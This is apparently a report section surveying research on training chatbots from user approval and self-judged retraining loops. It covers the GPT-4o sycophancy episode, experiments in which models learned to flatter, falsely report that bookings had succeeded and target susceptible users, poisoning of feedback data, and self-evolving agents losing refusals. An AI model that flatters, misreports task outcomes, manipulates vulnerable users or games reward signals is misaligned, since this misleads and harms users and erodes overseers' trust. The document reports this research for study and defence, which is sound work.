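A company that trains a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings learns only how users felt shortly after reading an answer, not how it affected them later. Approval is a proxy for what the company presumably wants, which is an answer that is true and does the person some good. Approval and quality mostly go together, because people dislike answers that are useless or obviously wrong. But users can also approve of a pleasant answer that is bad for them. Someone who asks whether to send their boss an angry email may reward a "yes" and lose their job a week later, long after the rating has entered the training data. Users can also approve of an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. If a chatbot says it has booked a flight, the message looks the same whether or not the booking went through.

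The best-known result is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who got sycophantic replies about a conflict with someone else rated the replies 0.38 points higher in quality and their likelihood of returning 0.51 points higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right (by 1.08 points) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.53 points). A company that trained on quality ratings and likelihood of returning would worsen both of these effects without measuring them.

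People who choose a sycophantic chatbot often know they are choosing to feel understood rather than to get better advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful.

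In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated a strongly sycophantic chatbot higher for respect than a deliberately objective one (4.47 versus 3.66), but the ordinary, unmodified chatbot did about as well as the sycophantic versions. Users seem to have punished bluntness more than they rewarded extra praise, which suggests that more flattery does not always earn more approval. They also exchanged about the same number of messages with every version, so rewarding longer conversations would not have favoured flattery in that study.

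### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI explained what went wrong with its April update, first briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and then at length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small adjustments separately and then combine them in a single model. During reinforcement learning, they score answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they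 weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gave these signals, but invented numbers show how a useful new signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points higher. If the thumbs signal gets a share $w$ of the total weight, the candid answer's overall lead is

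$$(1-w) - 3w = 1 - 4w$$

The candid answer leads by 0.2 points at a share of 20%, but at 30% it trails by 0.2 and training favors the other answer. This can happen even if the thumbs signal is right about nearly everything else.

OpenAI then tested the combined model offline, on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. That test relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it partly measured what training had rewarded, as Cursor's test of Composer may have.

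Expert testers also spent time talking to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style, but some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The quick recovery depended on having an older checkpoint.

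Humans oversaw the retraining in this episode, although people often cite it as a warning about automated training. It belongs at about 2 or 3 on the report's five-point scale of oversight. People chose the reward signals, read the results, tried the model themselves and approved the release. Some of them had doubts, which the company overruled because the measurements were favourable. Adding a human reviewer before release is therefore not enough if that person can't refuse approval without a measurement to support the objection.

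To address this, OpenAI committed to new rules that treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

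Users exposed the problem within days, much as Cursor's engineers argue that real users expose a coding assistant's tricks. But users had also approved the same model in the A/B test. Rating one reply is different from deciding, after a weekend of use, that the chatbot has become insufferable. In its first account, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

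### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on user approval (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers retrained the latest version on the approval and disapproval it had just received.

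They built four kinds of conversation in which approval and the user's interests could diverge:

- Users with a destructive urge, such as drug use or theft, asked for therapeutic support and liked replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them.
- Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of the trip.
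- Users were unsure about a risky choice, such as trying smoking, and went on to give better ratings if they took the risk and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their opinions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the method only reinforced replies the model happened to produce. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion weights learned similar behaviour.

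In those runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population, in which most users gave sensible feedback and a few rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Any cue that correlated with the different ratings was enough for the model to do this, even without a label such as "gullible".

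Averages would almost completely hide such a problem. If targeting raised approval among the 2% from 20% to 90% and changed nothing for anyone else, overall approval would rise by 1.4 points, which would look like a modest success on a dashboard. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with the affected users.

The standard tests didn't reveal it either. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and in the version where 2% of users were susceptible, there was no difference.

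### How the filters and AI judges fared

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly in the therapy conversations, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' benchmark scores, so a developer who looked only at those would have thought the remedy had worked.

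The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers compared a general instruction to spot harm, a longer list of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that trained the model against the vetoed replies rather than only discarding them. The vetoes often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead. This behaviour would be harder for a judge or a user to notice, since a remark about bad weather in New York can be good advice.

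Part of the explanation is that a filter changes which bad examples remain. The judge removed blatant cases from the therapy and political conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. If a judge catches 95% of harmful replies, the 5% left in the training set are the ones that are hard for it to detect.

The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had rewarded it for winning approval. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. At the least, a reviewer should not treat these justifications as evidence that the advice is good for the user.

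The study's largest weakness is that all its users were simulated. They rewarded harm because the researchers' instructions led them to, and real susceptible users may be rarer or give less consistent ratings. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten exchanges did not produce significantly more harm. The experiment shows only that if a small group reliably rewards harmful replies and the model can tell who they are, ordinary training on approval can teach it to target them with such replies.

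### Does approval create sycophancy or amplify it?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on preferences makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. They assume a common form of training that raises the reward but penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees with the user's mistake scores $\Delta$ more than every answer that corrects it. If $p$ is the probability of agreeing before training and $p'$ the probability afterwards,

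$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times e^{\beta\Delta}$$

Here $\beta$ stands for how strongly training favours high reward. Suppose the model agrees with a mistake 20% of the time and $\beta\Delta = 1$. Training raises the odds of agreement from 0.25 to 0.68, so the model now agrees 40% of the time. If the model is confident enough in the right answer to agree only 0.1% of the time, the same training raises that to about 0.3%. Training on approval therefore does the most damage where the model was already uncertain.

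The formula describes a single round of training. Over repeated rounds, if the developer measures the penalty from the newest checkpoint each time, the increase compounds, as it did for the flattering assistant, and three rounds take the model from 20% to 83%. The increase doesn't compound if the developer always measures the penalty from the original model.

The gap $\Delta$ comes from raters' comparisons and depends on how strongly they prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer. For example, raters might compare one agreeing answer with ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but the tenth is so clear and tactful that they prefer it 99% of the time. Overall, they would choose agreement in 54% of the comparisons. On the log-odds scale that reward models use, however, the nine mild preferences for agreement add up to 3.6 and the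 strong preference for the tenth correction contributes −4.6, so the average correction gets the higher reward. Well-written corrections can thus outweigh a mild preference for agreement.

Real reward models seem to favour agreeing with the user on some questions and correcting the user on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. When the researchers then optimised for reward by generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest score, agreement with the wrong answer became more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

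They also conjecture that, because raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the reply. ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are almost always rating a reply to their own message, while paid raters can judge replies to questions that other people wrote. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but Williams and colleagues give a separate reason to expect user ratings to be easier to exploit. A conversation contains a good deal of information about the user who will rate it, whereas a model usually has no information about a paid rater.

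The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising above its level before training. Shapira and colleagues prove that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but they didn't train a model with it. The remedy needs software that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult because people often express agreement by what they leave out. Training against an imperfect detector would also give the model a new proxy to exploit.

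Evidence from open models suggests that some sycophancy arises before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families whose developers had released a checkpoint from every stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, and before any training on preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one family, SmolLM3, the model gave up correct answers under pressure 53% of the time before preference training and 48% of the time after it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the example answers developers choose for fine-tuning may matter more than users' taste for flattery.

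Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model changes its answer conflates how strongly a user's claim influences the model with how firmly the model held its answer initially. Later training changes that firmness much more than it changes the influence of the user's claim.

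These results don't rule out approval as a cause in the GPT-4o case. The open models went through one pass of preference training on fixed datasets, while OpenAI gave live users' ratings new influence over a model already in use. The results do suggest that a feedback loop starts with a model that is already quite sycophantic. Developers also take many of their example answers from existing models, so some apparent faults in the examples may come from those models' earlier training on approval.

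### What the ratings in a real chatbot reward

The best evidence from real ratings comes from Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 for ones that could lead people to believe false things, hand over their moral judgements, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, found in 0.076% of conversations. Typically the user wanted a belief confirmed, Claude confirmed it, and the user built on it. Some of these users believed they were under surveillance or had a divine mission.

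In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained on these ratings without correction would teach the model to have more of these conversations. They also became more common in Anthropic's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but note that the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

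The comparison doesn't show that any particular user would have rated a more challenging reply lower, because people discussing a relationship or a spiritual experience may simply rate more generously than programmers with a bug. The researchers therefore also tested a preference model, a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It also sometimes gave the higher score to the reply with more potential for harm, so professional training data had at best reduced the problem.

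Some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". If they had rated the draft when they first saw it, the log would show only that they liked it. Few people return to a chatbot to report such regrets, so most would never reach the training data.

### Changing users instead of serving them

Training can make a recommender better at predicting what its current users will click, but the recommender can also become more accurate by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. A news site that shows inflammatory stories may drive away moderate readers and deepen the interests of those who stay. Its predictions then improve, even though it has learned nothing more about its original users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this kind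 of change and asked when training rewards it.

The change itself isn't always bad. A collision warning works by making drivers avoid the crash it predicted. A model that could gain from such a change also won't necessarily learn to cause it. If training credits each recommendation only with the immediate click, updates can't directly reward a recommendation for its effect on someone's tastes next month. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" in that case, because it exists but the training method doesn't respond to it.

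One experiment used a very small game to test whether a learner trained only on immediate reward would still give up reward now to get more later. On every turn, the learner either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately but gains a full point on the next turn. This resembles giving up some approval now to make a user easier to please later. A learner trained only on immediate reward should defect every time, and simple learners almost always did.

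Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a standard technique for tuning a model's settings. It runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward still counted only the present turn, but learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the benefits, so they scored well and the software copied them. Another method, Q-learning, also produced cooperation in three out of five runs, without copying. The learner repeated the same action many times in a row, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefits of having cooperated the turn before, and it wrongly attributed those benefits to its current action.

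A simulated news recommender gave a similar result. By design, its readers always became more interested in whatever topic they saw, and they gradually left if the articles didn't suit them. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also caused faster and larger changes in the readers. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

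The same kind of selection can happen at companies that retrain on user behaviour. A company could train every update on immediate reactions, then choose between candidate checkpoints by how many users are still active after a month. A checkpoint that happened to make people dependent on it would win that comparison, and the next round would start from it, even though no single update had rewarded the model for creating dependence. This is an inference from a toy experiment, and nobody has shown it happening in a real product.

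After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Later ratings should reflect regrets that immediate ratings miss, such as a user's regret over sending an angry email. But a longer period also gives training more opportunity to reward changes in the user. Someone who has come to rely on a chatbot's praise may be sincerely satisfied with it a year later. Long-term ratings can't distinguish between giving users what they originally wanted and changing what they want.

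Krueger and colleagues suggest repeatedly switching each learner between copies of the environment, so that another learner collects the benefit of any investment it makes. A company could imitate this by regularly reassigning users among the candidate models, so that no candidate gets credit for users it has changed. The method reduced cooperation in the game to nearly the level of the simple learners, but it did not work well for the simulated news recommender.

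### Hostile users

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of what happens when some users mean harm. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016, promising that it would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and the company took it offline. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people who had exploited a weakness.

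The public record doesn't establish that trolls retrained Tay, though writers often describe it that way. Some of its worst messages repeated what users had told it to say, which requires no learning. Others could have come from stored conversations that it drew on when replying. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published enough technical detail to show whether any of the model's weights changed while Tay was online. Tay is therefore weak evidence about retraining, but it does show how quickly a hostile group can find a way to change a system's public behaviour through the messages they send it.

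Better evidence came from *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether one person with no special access could alter a model for everyone, using only an ordinary user's prompts and ratings. The researchers used two open models with about 7 billion weights each and mixed the hostile feedback with ordinary feedback from a public dataset. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal on as many as 65% of test questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to 81%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a release check based on such tests would have let the altered version through.

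Those figures come from questions with two possible answers. On open questions, the models mostly reverted to their earlier knowledge. Even with 5,000 hostile examples in a set of 10,000, only 16% of open answers contained the false claim. Insecure programming was much easier to spread, and the flaw appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers after 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is harder to teach a model something that contradicts its knowledge than to reinforce a bad habit it already has. The second kind of change is more worrying in a coding assistant that learns from its users, because the insecure code still runs.

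In these experiments, a large volume of honest feedback gave less protection against a few hostile users than one would expect, because the number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Ordinary ratings concern thousands of unrelated subjects, so they don't counteract the one claim that all the hostile ratings support.

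Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern in pretraining, a language model's first stage of training. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant across these sizes, and they saw the same dynamics in fine-tuning. A company therefore can't assume that a larger user base makes it safer, because a larger platform gives attackers more opportunities and may not require more effort from them.

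Both studies used fairly small models, and commercial systems may have protections that outsiders can't examine. Hillel and colleagues reported the weakness to the major companies and called for closer auditing of user feedback. Based on these results, a company can limit how much any one account contributes to training, look for groups of ratings that support the same unusual claim, and test new checkpoints with open questions and realistic coding tasks as well as general benchmarks. It can also keep a user's feedback in that user's own memory or settings instead of training the shared model on it. For systems that learn from follow-up messages, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest giving the model principles for interpreting what users write, though they haven't tested how well that resists an attack.

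Any such filter can flag honest feedback as suspicious. If twenty pharmacists give low ratings to answers with the same wrong dosage while thousands of other users approve of them, the pharmacists' ratings form a small cluster that contradicts the majority and looks coordinated. A filter that removed the cluster would discard the only feedback from people who had noticed the mistake.

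## What happens over many rounds when nobody checks the lessons?

When no person reviews a retraining loop, software selects the examples the model learns from. If it selects bad examples, the mistakes can carry into later rounds, because the model trained on them produces the next round's examples. Most experiments stop after a few rounds, too early to show whether such mistakes fade or build up. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night in 127 separate runs, each lasting between two weeks and a year.

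### Learning every night for a year

Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion weights, as an assistant in a simulated online shop called WebShop. A typical request is for men's size 6.5 loafers under $60. The model searches and clicks through pages until it buys something or reaches the 15-step limit. WebShop scores each purchase by how well the product's type, features, options and price match the request.

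Every day followed the same cycle:

1. The model attempted 30 new requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt.
2. A judge decided which attempts became lessons.
3. Overnight, software fine-tuned the model on the new lessons and replayed recent ones. The original weights stayed fixed, and all the learning went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights.
4. The next morning, the updated model took an exam of 50 requests that it never trained on.

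The exam result did not affect the loop, since a model that failed was still used and still trained on the next day's lessons. This puts the loop at point 5 on the scale of oversight, where no person is involved in any step. Kongsilp compared several judges, with five runs for each. The untrained model scored about 13 out of 100.

| Judge | Basis for its decisions | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
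| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 62 | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the user gave, read without error | Not given | 42 |
| Self-judging | The model's opinion of its own attempt | 55 | 27 |
| Self-judging with feedback | The same, plus the user's words | 45 | 23 |
| None | The model never learns | Not given | 14 |

By day 14, every self-judging run had fallen below its own day-7 score, and with so few runs, the average scores were not reliably better than those with no learning. A developer who stopped at day 7 would have concluded that self-judging works almost as well as knowing the truth.

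Kongsilp followed five new runs of self-judging with feedback for a year, and the extra time didn't help. They peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to their starting level of 15 by day 14, and averaged 5 at the end of the year, with three of the five at zero. A single run judged by the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Changing the adapter didn't prevent the decline either, even with designs that froze earlier learning.

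The scores measure a narrow skill. The model learned almost nothing except to finish the purchase. It bought something on 19% of exam requests before training and on 99% after two weeks of lessons judged by the true outcome. The purchases got no better (their average score went from 67 to 63). In the runs that Kongsilp describes as "collapsed", the model had mostly stopped buying. This is different from model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model-written text first lose rare cases and then lose quality. A subtler skill might decay more slowly, or in ways that are harder to see.

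Part of the gap between judges may come from extra training. Under every judge except the true outcome, the model got a second try at attempts judged bad, and it also trained on pairs of failed and successful tries.

### When "thank you" means failure

Users, rather than the model itself, can judge the model's work. Kongsilp trained a separate small model to read the request and the user's reaction, but not what the assistant had done. This small model was frozen during the runs, so the assistant's training could not change its standards. With a simulated user who reacted plainly to each purchase, four of five runs were between 34 and 59 on day 14.

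The next simulated user behaved more like a person, sometimes giving up politely or moving on without comment. With an improved version of the frozen judge, two of five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had learned from between one and three polite thank-yous for failed work. In one case the assistant had bought no loafers, and the user left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this its top score, with 92% confidence.

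So few lessons could do so much damage because the model had little else to learn from. Under these frozen judges, a run collected at most six lessons on its first night, so one failed attempt could make up most of the training. Training on an attempt that ended without a purchase made the model buy less often, so more attempts failed. The simulated user politely gave up on about half of the attempts without a purchase, which gave the judge more thank-yous to misread. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failed attempts.

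A third version of the judge scored a reaction only if it first judged it to be a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it wrongly counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of the five runs with this judge were between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single give-up on the first night.

One such failure is unsurprising even with a 1% error rate. An untrained model fails to buy on roughly 24 of its 30 daily attempts, and the user politely gives up on about 12 of those. The chance of at least one misreading on the first night is then about $1 - 0.99^{12}$, or 11%. Across five runs, the chance that at least one starts with a bad lesson is about 45%. Even a 1% error rate can therefore be too high for a loop where one early mistake may be permanent.

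Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score (−1 would mean that a higher share always went with a lower score). The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, which had no failed attempts among their lessons. Kongsilp points out that the correlation is also partly circular, because a model that has stopped buying can only produce failed attempts.

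The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a frozen judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it never learned anything. Bad lessons explain the results of the self-judging runs less well. Failed attempts made up between 17% and 47% of their lessons, but that share only weakly separated the good runs from the bad.

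### When the customer can't see the result

The shopping user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp removed that advantage with τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service for airlines, shops and phone companies. Success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, the agent failed to do it, and the customer thanked it warmly. The judge correctly read the thanks as sincere, and the failure became a lesson. About 80% of the lessons were failures of this kind.

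That share is so high partly because the agents failed most of their tasks. In shop conversations recorded before any training, the judge found apparent approval after 50% of completed tasks and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, an agent that completes only 11 tasks in 100 would get approval for about 5.5 successes and 5.3 failures, so about half of its lessons would be wrong. In airline conversations, apparent approval was more common after failed tasks (30%) than after completed ones (6%). Some airline requests break the rules, so the right answer is to refuse, and a refused customer has less reason to say thanks.

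After 30 days, the share of exam tasks completed by models with 1.7 billion weights had fallen from 23% to 4%. For models with 0.6 billion weights, it had fallen from 21% to 15%. Even lessons chosen by the true outcome lowered the larger models' overall score, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those lessons came from airline tasks, where the small models succeeded most often. The larger models' airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while their score on phone support, which they never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three runs, and there was no untrained comparison, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

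All of this work used tiny models and simulated users. Real customers may be ruder, which would make their feedback more informative, or they may return a wrong item a week later, which is a more reliable signal than their thanks. But many of them can't check the work either, such as whether a chatbot really booked the flight it said it did.

### Why correct lessons can still fail

The four shopping runs that did well at first under the third judge later declined. They fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 36–44 on day 30 and 9–22 on day 60. Only 2–10% of their lessons were failed attempts. But the judge accepted so few reactions as clear approval that the runs got about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the true outcome was used as the judge.

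Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded, but one possible explanation is repetition. Each night's training replays the most recent 150 steps, which come from roughly 40 to 50 lessons. A lesson stays in that set for about two days when 20 are added daily, but for three weeks when only two are, so the model trains repeatedly on a few old attempts and any bad lessons among them. Having few lessons may not be enough to cause the fading, since some earlier runs learned from at most seven lessons in total and still held their gains until day 14. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would help settle the question.

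Plentiful and verified lessons can fail too. The file-cleaning model that Ng and Dodgson studied, which has 7 billion weights, trained on its own successes for up to ten rounds, and software checked every success. The agent had to delete at least 5% of the disposable files, leave protected files alone and keep the system working. The experiment varied only the training objective, the formula that training tries to minimise:

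$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \log p_i + \lambda K$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens in the training examples. In ordinary fine-tuning, every weight $w_i$ is 1. In a weighted variant, $w_i$ equals $p_i$, so tokens the model finds unlikely count for less. If a token has a probability of 10%, ordinary fine-tuning pushes its score up with a strength of 0.90 and the weighted variant with a strength of 0.09. At a probability of 90%, the two strengths are nearly equal (0.10 and 0.09). $K$ measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the frozen base model's, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving.

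| Objective | Success at round 6 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | All runs stopped by round 8, with too few successes to train on |
| Ordinary with anchor | 3.0% | All runs stopped by round 8 |
| Weighted | 22.2% | One of three runs stopped, and the others averaged 40.8% at round 10 |
| Weighted with anchor | 61.5% | 92.3% at round 10 |

Early results were again misleading. The weighted objective without an anchor led from the second round of data collection to the fourth, then lost much of its success. Data from a poor checkpoint could still be useful. Ng and Dodgson retrained the base model on the data behind the models with 22.2% success, using the anchored, weighted objective, and success averaged 66.8%. A developer who keeps the training data as well as the checkpoints may therefore be able to fix a failing loop without collecting more data.

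A high success rate can also hide a loss of variety. In one run that switched to the anchored objective partway through, the number of tasks the model completed on a 200-task test rose from 80 to 187 in a single round, while the number of different scripts it wrote fell from 190 to 22. A model that relies on a few scripts can fail when none of them suits a user's file system.

The experiment covers one model, one task and three starting datasets, so it doesn't establish that the anchored objective is best in general. Ordinary fine-tuning on true outcomes kept working for a year in Kongsilp's shop, where the model had to learn little more than how to finish a purchase. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that checking each lesson does not guarantee that the loop as a whole will keep working.

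### Safety can decline while the task score rises

The judges in these experiments measured only success at the task. A model can get better at its task while losing behaviour that the lessons didn't cover, such as refusing to write malware. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses in agents that improve themselves by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent runs). The researchers set up all of these loops, and no agent started one unasked.

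| What changed | Model or agent | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, from self-made coding tasks | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion weights | Refuses to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights, from practice on its own failures | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Completes unsafe actions | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory only | Qwen3-Coder, 480 billion weights | Refuses to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
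| Workflow only | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | Refuses to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |

The coding models in the first row learned by inventing problems and solving them, with a program checking the answers. Shao and colleagues found that safety declined even when the data the models generated contained nothing explicitly harmful. On a general test of harmful requests, the same model's share of safe answers fell less, from 70.5% to 63.5%. Safety probably declined because the training rewarded only completing tasks, so nothing maintained the models' tendency to refuse.

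Several of these models refused few malicious requests to begin with, so their refusal rates had little room to fall. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) started from three chat models that refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, they refused about 70–75%, and most of the drop came in the first 200 steps. The pattern was similar across model families and for both training methods tested.

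In the memory experiment, the agent worked through software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. With those notes in its input, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and its rate of producing working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Testing new weights before release can't catch this change, because the weights stayed the same.

Memory can also make an agent's behavior worse suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job lasting 100 rounds, an agent behaved safely until round 60, when it began to make unsafe decisions. Shao and colleagues traced the change to a high rating the agent had received after granting an unreasonable refund request. After that, it treated refunds as the way to get good ratings. In another test, using memories written by the researchers, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply, because reassurance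 had worked before. Leading models of 2025 put past ratings ahead of the user's or company's interests in more than 60% of such scenarios. None did so without the memories. The researchers chose the memories to test this weakness, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

Agents that write their own tools can also behave unsafely when they reuse them. Shao and colleagues gave eight models a harmless task that called for a new tool, then a riskier task where the tool might be reused. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behaviour. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, leaving ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In nearly half of the unsafe cases, the tool itself was sound but the agent used it unsafely, so a security scan when the tool was first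 made would not have caught them. Shao and colleagues recommend a second check each time an agent reuses a tool, but they haven't tested it.

The tested fixes recovered only part of the loss. Extra safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%. Telling the memory-based coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that storing examples of refusals in memory also reduces unsafe behaviour, but makes the agents refuse harmless requests.

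### Would a larger model judge itself well enough?

A more capable model should recognise more of its own mistakes, and Kongsilp's models were too small to rule this out. Some evidence supports self-judging even in a small model. On four tests of medical, scientific and research questions in *Grad2Reward* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion weights learned almost as much from its own judgments as from those of models with up to 30 billion. But that result compares models at the end of training, and Kongsilp's self-judging runs also looked good before they declined.

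*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied longer training on mathematics problems without an answer key. One common method has the model answer each question several times and rewards the most frequent answer. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15, training rewards 12 whether or not it is right. At first this worked about as well as training on the correct answers, because the most common answer was often right. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. This happened eventually in nearly every setting, and the most stable one lasted about 1,000 training steps before accuracy declined.

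Larger models didn't last longer in these tests. A model with 4 billion weights failed sooner than one with 1.7 billion, and one with 8 billion failed about 40 steps before one with 3 billion. He and colleagues suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to errors in the reward. Earlier training seemed to matter more than size, since models already fine-tuned on worked examples tended to last longer. All of these models are small by current standards, so the trend might not hold for larger ones.

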